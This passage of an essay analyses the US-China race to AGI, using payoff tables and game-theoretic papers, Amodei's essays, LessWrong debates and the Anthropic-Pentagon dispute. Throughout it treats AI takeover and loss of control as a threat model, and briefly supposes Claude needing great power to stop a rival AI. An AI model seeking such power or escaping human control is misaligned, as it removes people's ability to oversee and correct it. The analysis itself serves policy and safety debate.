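| 50% | 0.2 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 96% |

The first two rows use the range of 5 to 25 percent that a commenter attributed to Amodei. Someone who believed those figures, and thought a Chinese win would be nearly as bad as a takeover, should race unless China seemed quite likely to hold back. In the last row, which is closer to Tegmark's view, the United States should hold back unless it is almost certain that China won't. Two people who agree about China could therefore still give opposite advice because they disagree about alignment.

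If China is certain to race, the United States does better by racing too at any takeover risk below 100 percent. Holding back gives up the chance of winning without removing the risk, because China's AGI could also take over. But at a takeover risk of 95 percent, racing would be worth only 0.04 and holding back 0.01, and the United States would do much better by trying to make China less certain to race.

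Tegmark thinks the two countries could stop racing without an agreement. In reply to a commenter, Akash, he wrote that each government would prevent uncontrollable AGI at home out of self-interest, once its leaders understood the payoffs. They could then let companies sell "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control. In the calculation, self-interest is only certain to favor stopping when the takeover risk is 100 percent, because racing is then worth nothing whatever China does. At any lower risk, a leader who expects the other side to race may prefer a small chance of controlling AGI to none.

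Another commenter raised this objection and added that either country could set strict standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. The commenter thought Tegmark's plan could work if each side could trust the other to apply its standards everywhere, or if everyone knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable. That trust would require international cooperation, which Tegmark had hoped to do without at the start, and people still disagreed about whether AGI could be controlled.

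The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that the takeover risk is the same whether one country races or both do, but Tegmark's third step is that competition raises it. Take the row with a 50 percent risk and a Chinese win worth 0.8, where racing is worth 0.48. If staying out led China to take more care, and this reduced the risk to below 40 percent, the United States should stay out even if China were certain to race. With a Chinese win worth 0.2, no reduction would be enough, because even a perfectly safe Chinese AGI would be worth only 0.2, while racing is worth 0.42.

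The calculation also leaves out that a race probably brings AGI sooner, which gives people less time to learn how to control it. The amount of safety work may also depend on the size of the lead, because a country that is far ahead can do more of it than one barely ahead. Countries also have options between racing flat out and stopping. One commenter pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on several occasions while competing intensely.

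### Models in which the countries choose how careful to be

Formal models of AI races address some of these omissions. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each developer in the model decides once how much safety work to do, and more safety work means slower progress. In Roussel and colleagues' summary, competition makes developers skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. But the model doesn't allow losing control to be worse than living under a hostile rival's supremacy, so it can't represent the belief that most worries Tegmark.

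Roussel and colleagues drop this restriction. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses is slower but perfectly safe. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, losing to the rival is worth 0. Losing control harms both states by an amount C, which can be as large as one likes.

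Suppose that the two states are level and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. From the formulas in the paper, each state will then pause if the other does once C is above about 1.6. But it will pause while the other races only once C is above about 8.9. This gives three cases:

- Below 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

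Tegmark's suicide race is the last case. The middle case is less hopeful, because both states would rather pause together but may race out of distrust.

The numbers in the earlier calculation convert to this scale. If a Chinese win is worth 0.2, C is 0.25, and both states race. If a Chinese win is worth 0.8, C is 4, and the United States would pause if it trusted China to do the same. The model's result therefore depends heavily on how bad a controlled Chinese AGI would be and on how likely anyone is to lose control.

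In the same model, a lead makes the leading state readier to pause, because it can slow down and still expect to win. This gives Amodei some support, but a lead also makes the other state less ready to pause, since cutting corners may be its only chance of winning. When the gap is large, the leader may pause while the other state races. The model also makes pausing look better than it may be, because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that a state can pause and still win.

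*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the real situation as the middle case, which it calls a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, which would make this a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two numbers is closer to the truth.

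To defend the low number, Katzke and Futerman start from two things they think supporters of a race must believe, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that it could give such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up. But very fast improvement is also when control is hardest, and an AI that can defeat any army is the worst kind to lose control of. Rivals that saw it coming might attack before it was finished, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power at home. On this argument, the strongest reasons to race are also reasons to expect the race to end badly.

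This argument works well against anyone who expects a single breakthrough to decide everything, but less well against the entente. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" as an example of the assumption. But in that passage he describes a coalition using an advantage that may be only temporary to win over other countries, which doesn't require a sudden leap. Their argument is stronger against his later suggestion that AI could improve AI until a temporary lead becomes durable.

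They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. But if inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same government would hold back. It wouldn't need to be certain about China, as long as it thought China was less likely to build a superintelligence than the United States was to lose control of its own.

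In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion, that racing is in nobody's self-interest, from nearly the opposite premise. They doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, so the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing think. They also argue that racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear powers less stable and safety research less effective. Cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could in their view stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage with much less risk than racing.

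A critic can't fully rely on both papers, because one treats the advantage as decisive and the other doubts that it is. But together they show that supporters of a race have something to explain either way. If the advantage is decisive, they have to explain why rivals would let it happen and how the winner would keep control, and if it isn't, why coming second would be so bad.

### Does more danger slow a race down?

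One might expect countries to be more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in the last stage of a race they won't be. In the simplest version of his model, the winner takes everything, and there is a chance π that the AI is safe. A safe AI is worth V to whoever deploys it, deploying it costs I, and an unsafe one costs everyone D. The two options are then worth:

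- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The cost of disaster, D, is the same in both lines and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, and a disaster costs 100. A country will then deploy an AI worth more than 2, although the expected benefits exceed the expected costs only if it is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". If a disaster costs ten times as much, the upper limit rises to 1,002 and the lower limit stays at 2.

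He says nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason a country has to wait, but waiting doesn't protect it in the same way from somebody else's AGI.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if you don't. The earlier calculation led to the same conclusion for the same reason in the case where China is certain to race. Tan intends his model to describe a race already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and can keep cooperating if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. His result is therefore a reason to reach an agreement early, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

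Danger can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a disaster, D, multiplied by the difference in the probability that each side's AI is safe. If D is 100 and a country believes its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, the premium is 10. His example is Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. The premium is a good reason to go first for a side that really is safer, but both sides can believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

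Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that danger can slow a race down if developers are able to react to each other. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, there is a continuing chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this chance doesn't fall as the gap widens. The outcome depends on the level of danger:

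- When it is low, the firms race.
- When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can settle into keeping pace.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race, but only 10 percent if they keep pace with safety research. Once the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10 percent a year, it outweighs the extra growth, and both firms do better by keeping pace. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead. But the leader can reduce its own risk by slowing down, which a country in Tan's model can't do because its rival is about to deploy anyway.

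This model is the best formal support for Tegmark's belief that self-interest can end a race without a treaty, and it doesn't require disaster to be certain. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster, and note that firms that cared about harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back. But they assume that both firms know how great the danger is, and people in the real dispute disagree about this more than about almost anything else.

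*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes rivalry between developers from two other reasons to move fast. Developers want the benefits sooner, and they don't bear all of the risk they create. A deal with China would weaken the rivalry, but an American company could still move faster than is good for everyone else.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking away more attractive. A secret military project like the one Tegmark's commenter described would create the same problem between countries, because each government would have to decide whether to slow down based on what the other chose to reveal.

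## Would a lead for democracies protect freedom?

The case for racing also depends on how bad it would be for the United States if China won and kept control of its AI. Amodei's writing suggests he thinks it would be very bad. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the reason he gave in 2024 for wanting democracies to set the terms: "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate".

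In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why it might also be permanent. A dictator today needs people to carry out orders, and most people will refuse orders they find too cruel. AI could remove the need for those people. Armed drones could follow every citizen around, and a model that read everyone's messages could list the people who disagree with the government, even those who had never said so openly. A personal AI that had known someone for years could shape their opinions. The government could also take strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

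Amodei considers some reasons for hope and finds them weak. Nuclear weapons might deter an army equipped with AI, but AI might find the submarines that carry them. Or a government might take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment to threaten nuclear war. Defensive AI might counter drones and hacking, but only if it were about as good as the attacker's AI. Even a balance of power could divide the world into blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each dictatorship safe from being overthrown by its own people.

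If that last possibility is right, a lead could protect democracies from conquest and still leave more than a billion people in China under a government they could never remove. To help them, the entente would have to keep powerful AI from Beijing indefinitely, or use its own AI to limit what Beijing did with it. Amodei hopes a dominant coalition could contain autocracies in this way, and he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken them from the inside. American models are less than a year ahead, so democracies would have little time to do this.

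### Dictatorship or loss of control?

Under *The Hopium Wars*, Noosphere89 wrote that people who worry a lot about AI tend to think loss of control is very likely and permanent authoritarianism much less so. Another commenter suggested that they might really disagree about only one of these. A dictator can use AI to stay in power only if humans control the AI, so:

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism | humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

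The vertical bar means "if". Suppose two people both see a 60 percent chance of lasting authoritarianism if humans keep control. An optimist about alignment is 90 percent confident that humans will keep control, so the overall chance of lasting authoritarianism is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. A pessimist gives humans a 20 percent chance of keeping control and gets 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent. Although they share the 60 percent estimate, the optimist thinks lasting authoritarianism is more than five times as likely as loss of control, and the pessimist thinks it is less than a sixth as likely.

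Suppose that a race won by the United States would cut the 60 percent to 30, but would also make humans 10 percentage points less likely to keep control. The table shows what each person should expect.

| | Humans keep control | Lasting authoritarianism | Loss of control | Neither disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, no race | 90% | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Optimist, race | 80% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
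| Pessimist, no race | 20% | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Pessimist, race | 10% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

Racing is much better than not racing for the optimist, and slightly worse for the pessimist. The optimist should accept the race unless it lowers the chance of control below about 51 percent, a fall of nearly 40 points. The pessimist should accept it only if the fall is less than nine points.

Some people who fear China still oppose racing. One LessWrong commenter, a self-described hawk, was against building AGI at all. The commenter thought that even if the United States had AGI today, nobody could trust it enough to use it safely, so it would not be much use for defending liberal democracy.

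The table treats the two disasters as equally bad, which is also disputed. If lasting authoritarianism is less than a third as bad as losing control, even the optimist should not race in this example. In a LessWrong thread in June 2026, a commenter from outside the United States said that permanent subjugation would be as bad as death or worse. Another commenter agreed about the most sadistic leaders but not about the other 99 percent, saying that a leader who owned everything and needed nobody might let people starve, or might share with friends who shared with their own friends, until most people had something. Neither claimed to have settled the question, and one pointed out that AI safety strategy depends on the answer.

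Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that even someone who fears a dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that both countries could keep improving AI they could control, and that nuclear deterrence would discourage each from trying to conquer the other.

This may work against conquest, but it does little to prevent repression. Tegmark would still allow tool AI, which is all a government needs to watch its citizens. The Chinese government could apply strict safety standards to its surveillance models and still use them to find dissidents. Noosphere89 had already said that human control of AI could become frightening very quickly, and worried more about the people in control than about the technical problem of controlling AI.

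### American or Chinese control

The table also depends on the assumption that an American win would make lasting authoritarianism much less likely. A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* who lived in neither the United States nor China asked whether anyone had actually argued that the Americans were the good guys. The commenter preferred American culture but had the impression that the United States was more violent and reckless.

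One commenter answered that the United States is a working democracy and China is not, and that public opinion will affect how a government accountable to voters uses AGI. The commenter argued that Americans would benefit first, but that their government could share new technologies at almost no cost and, once factories could largely run and copy themselves, make the whole world much richer. It would have a selfish reason to do so, since generosity would be a cheap way to make friends. The commenter accepted that the United States was more violent in some ways, but thought China's persecution of the Uyghurs was a different sort of violence from anything the US government had done recently.

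Another commenter thought this answer addressed the wrong issue. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, the commenter argued, so they have more reason to care about foreign policy, and people who live far from both the United States and China are more likely to be bombed by the United States. The entente gives them another reason for doubt, because it offers the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting the coalition instead of sharing them unconditionally.

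Neither country's record is a very good guide to what it would do with AGI. The commenter who had asked the question wondered whether China fights fewer wars because its culture is more peaceful or because it is weaker. If weakness is the reason, AGI could remove that restraint. But AGI would also remove some of the restraints on the United States, which has used force fairly often even when it had rivals to worry about. Accountability to voters is a better reason to prefer American control, as long as that accountability survives. The commenter who relied on this argument, writing a few weeks before the 2024 presidential election, thought it "pretty questionable" whether it would.

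An article in Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, called Amodei's picture of democracies fighting autocracies childlike and Manichean. It argued that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. He worries about everyone else because a country whose army had powerful AI could defeat countries without it as easily as humans could defeat mice. But that is a reason to worry about any country with such a lead, including the United States.

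Even people who prefer American to Chinese control of AI may object to having to choose between the two. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* states a preference, if forced, for "the US AI dystopia over the Chinese AI dystopia", but does not accept that these are the only options.

### Who would hold the power?

A democracy that won the race might also stop being democratic. Under *The Hopium Wars*, one commenter asked who would have final control of the government's AI. If the president did, the country would remain a democracy only as long as the president wanted it to. A small technical staff would operate the AI, and the commenter had seen little discussion of how a democratic government could control it and remain democratic. The commenter sometimes joked about giving control to Switzerland, but wouldn't trust Swiss officials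 with that much power either.

This essentially applies Amodei's argument about dictators to democracies. If AI lets a dictator rule without other people's cooperation, it could do the same for an elected president. Amodei largely accepts this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as his second most severe worry, after the Chinese Communist Party. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters are third and AI companies are fourth. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

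Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. His main fear is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to oversee such systems.

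Existing law may not stop a democracy from using AI to spy on its own citizens. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation to guard against this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

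Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to warn about AI companies. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but they have models and expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people whom they could try to brainwash. He doesn't think ordinary corporate governance can handle this risk. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, for example, or let one person use huge amounts of compute without accounting for it.

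In the June 2026 LessWrong thread about *When AI builds itself*, a commenter asked Anthropic to acknowledge, at least in principle, the risk of concentrated power. Another asked "Alignment to whom?", since a perfectly obedient AI could still serve a tyrant. Someone replied that Anthropic, in the constitution it uses to train Claude's values, instructs Claude to avoid concentrating power inappropriately or undermining checks and balances.

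Anthropic had therefore acknowledged the risk in both its constitution and Amodei's essay. But neither document binds the company very tightly, since it wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. A commenter also noticed that the clause might require Claude to stop a rival company's AI if that AI simply followed orders and its owner tried to seize power. Claude could need a great deal of power of its own to do so.

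### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government clashed over limits on military AI. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with the data company Palantir. In January, according to The Decoder, critics were already holding these ties against it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

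In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented and reports that President Trump also banned the company's products across the government. Anthropic sued, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which hardly suggested a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought that a model with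 too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon's position has some merit. A company that decides what an elected government's army may do also has a lot of power, and nobody voted for it. The Pentagon was also asking only for lawful uses. But two months before the designation, Amodei had warned that the law might permit surveillance on a scale lawmakers never imagined, so "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. And if the government disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought its AI elsewhere without ordering military contractors to stop doing business with the company.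 Hegseth gave that order, and Lin blocked it.

Some people on LessWrong were at least as worried about what the company and the government agreed on. The commenter who asked "Alignment to whom?" quoted Amodei's statement that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences" (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The commenter said that Anthropic and the other American labs had agreed to let the government use their models for blanket surveillance of foreigners, and that past US governments had helped repressive regimes in South America and Indonesia. The commenter concluded that nobody should help Anthropic align its AI until the company better explained whom the AI would serve.

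That conclusion goes too far for anyone who thinks an unaligned AI might kill everybody. But the commenter was right that Anthropic set its limit at the surveillance of Americans. The company gave up a great deal of business to defend that limit, and even if it wins in court, the limit will not protect the foreigners whom the entente hopes to win over.

The outcome for Americans is still undecided. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, and Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case is an early test of whether other branches of government will limit the executive's use of AI, as Amodei wanted.

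## Does calling for a lead make the race worse?

Amodei treats the race with China as a fact that democracies have to deal with. Many of his critics think he is helping to create it. Their complaint usually combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- **Talk of winning provokes China.** Evidence would be Chinese officials or companies changing their plans because of what Americans said, and not only because they lost access to chips.
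- **It persuades Washington to race or to reject regulation.** Evidence would be decisions that went differently because lawmakers or officials were worried about China.
- **It makes racing respectable among people who worry about AI safety.** Evidence would be researchers who joined a leading lab, or stopped objecting to one, because of the argument about China.

### What Amodei and Anthropic have said and done

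Critics also cite Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese companies had been getting around an existing ban through subsidiaries in other countries, and that their government could compel them to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers because of who owns them. It also reported that the new restriction could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That counts somewhat against the charge that Anthropic talks about China only to make money, though some of the customers it turned away were also potential competitors.

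In December, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and the industries it could transform. He said the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and did not seek coexistence. He asked the administration not to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, and warned that relaxing export controls could come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization.

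This goes further than Amodei's own argument. He told Schneider he wanted a lead of about two years, which the United States could use to work more carefully and to negotiate. A lead "as large as possible" has no upper limit, and a rival that doesn't want to coexist isn't a promising negotiating partner.

Amodei made his most quoted remark a month later at Davos, when President Trump was moving to allow the H200 sales. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he said the sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from Rep. Gabe Amo's office, describes a letter sent the week before by two senior House Democrats who also opposed the sales, saying they would undermine America's edge in the AI race.

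### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps it considers defensive, and another sees them as a threat and responds in kind. The first state then takes the response as proof it was right to worry. Both can end up in an arms race or a war that neither wanted. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, which a user linked on the EA Forum, faults Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It argues that his hostility toward China makes the danger he fears more likely.

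The entente fits this pattern quite well. The United States withholds chips so that a Chinese army with better AI can't defeat it. To Beijing, this looks like a rival cutting China off from a technology that the rival expects to decide who dominates. One of the rival's leading AI executives is also calling for "robust military superiority". China then spends more on its own chips, and people in Washington cite the spending as a reason for tighter controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of this kind as already under way. Rhodium expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

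Current Affairs also objects to the word "entente", which recalls the alliances that turned a local incident into a world war in 1914. The comparison is rather loose, because Amodei's coalition is mainly an arrangement for controlling and sharing technology, and he doesn't propose that its members promise to fight for one another. But his plan does divide the world into two sides.

A security dilemma explains an arms race best when both sides mainly want to be safe. If the Chinese government wants dominance whatever the United States does, as Chhabra told the Senate, then American restraint won't calm it. Current Affairs calls the China threat baseless. Each relies on the part of China's record that suits its case. Chhabra cites China's trade policy, and Current Affairs cites how seldom China has attacked other countries.

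A speech Xi Jinping gave in April 2025 can support both sides. He told a Politburo study session that China had to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra took this as evidence that China was mobilizing to overtake the United States. But Xi was speaking two and a half years after Washington restricted chip sales, and a government that only wanted to protect itself would also have tried to catch up. On the other hand, China had already announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the controls did not create that ambition.

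### Words or chip controls?

China would probably want its own chips even if no American had mentioned a race, because it can't buy Nvidia's best ones. Phenomenal World (2025), an online publication on political economy, wrote that the Biden-era chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese companies to innovate as to have held them back. If they did encourage innovation, the restrictions Amodei recommends may be provocative even if he argues for them politely.

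Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many rationalist readers, considered a version of this argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If making its own chips is about China's fifth national priority, a large American lead might frighten China into moving that to first, so perhaps the United States should sell China some chips and keep the lead modest. Alexander thought this too clever, since it means keeping the lead small now so that it can be bigger later. He added that anyone who believes this argument can't also object to safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the lead.

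The best evidence on whether rhetoric alone makes the race worse is an anecdote. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes an AI conference in Shanghai that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended in July 2025. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

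This is a plausible way for American rhetoric to do harm. Alexander suggests the same process could work in reverse, and that Chinese officials who favor safety may have more room to act if the United States takes it seriously. But the story is about one person's remark, which objected to the White House's words, not Amodei's. The Chinese government's public response to the plan was also fairly mild. Within days it released a document calling for international cooperation, according to The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, although The Loop considers the document a bid for influence as well.

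Geopolitechs thought that Amodei's essay on DeepSeek might have received more attention in China than in the United States. In chat groups of leading Chinese engineers, product managers and investors, many thought he was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts, and they found the essay small-minded. "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter," one wrote. Another grouped him with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI as Americans who wanted to restrict Chinese AI, and concluded that the field was now about "picking sides".

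The engineer whose rebuttal Geopolitechs published accepted that the controls might delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but expected Chinese companies to find other hardware and suppliers in the long run. The engineer also thought AI was less like nuclear weapons than like energy or cloud computing, which many countries end up having. Somebody who believes this has little reason to panic about an American lead. The replies show resentment, which may make cooperation harder, but they don't show anyone deciding to race because of Amodei. They also come from people in the industry, not from the officials who would make such a decision.

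### Is China racing to AGI?

Amodei can't have provoked a race that China had already joined, so China's strategy matters. Alexander describes it as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, and accepts that its models will be somewhat behind until then. It tries to keep the gap to one or two years by smuggling chips and copying American advances. It also tries to use its weaker models in factories, robots and drones before Americans do the same with their better ones.

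Alexander concludes that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would not be so relaxed about the United States getting there a year or two earlier. He makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. He says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, but China's published plans support much of it. Liu reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize the country's compute, a step Liu considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

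Opinion on AGI is more varied among Chinese scientists than in Silicon Valley. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI would need to interact with the physical world.

Some evidence suggests that the United States and China are in a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announced plan to invest one trillion yuan, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. Rendall and colleagues point out that the two countries don't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The travel advice is a small step toward them.

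Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their low spending may therefore reflect limited resources more than a lack of desire to spend. If so, the export controls may be part of the reason China isn't racing, and removing them to calm Beijing could intensify the race.

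Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet. In October 2026, writing with Rendall, they still thought China did not appear to be racing, at least in public. Published plans cannot rule out a secret program, but the evidence so far suggests that China is competing hard in AI without making an all-out national effort to reach AGI first.

This weakens the common reply that the race will happen whatever the United States does. In the calculation used earlier, it lowers the chance that China races even if the United States holds back. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs could no longer follow them and would have to make the next advances themselves, with far less compute. Amodei's worry remains, however, because as long as American labs keep going, a China less than a year behind them will get powerful AI soon after they do, whether or not it was trying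 to come first.

China could also change its mind. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Amodei might contribute to this less by frightening Chinese leaders than by convincing them that a temporary lead could become permanent. A government that sees AI as something like electricity can tolerate being a year behind, but one that agreed with Amodei would find this much harder. Rendall and colleagues add that disbelief in superintelligence may make a preventive war less likely, since few governments would risk nuclear war over what they consider science fiction.

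Amodei's critics have a similar problem. Tegmark also wants governments to understand how powerful AGI could be, and a leader might believe that but not his warning that nobody could control it.

### What persuaded Washington?

There is better evidence that talk of a race has affected American politics, but much of it concerns people other than Amodei. Liu based much of her article on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu compares what companies and investors said with the contracts, investments and policies they stood to gain.

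In her account, the industry was warning about Chinese competition long before Amodei's essays. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

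Other companies and investors have cited competition with China to oppose regulation much more directly than Amodei has. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill twelve days before Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in every proposal.

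In an earlier chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* makes a similar argument and adds that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

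This history shows that companies used the argument and often profited from it. It is weaker evidence that the argument changed what the government did, because some officials might have wanted the same policies anyway. Sacks told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done, but she didn't say which proposals would otherwise have failed.

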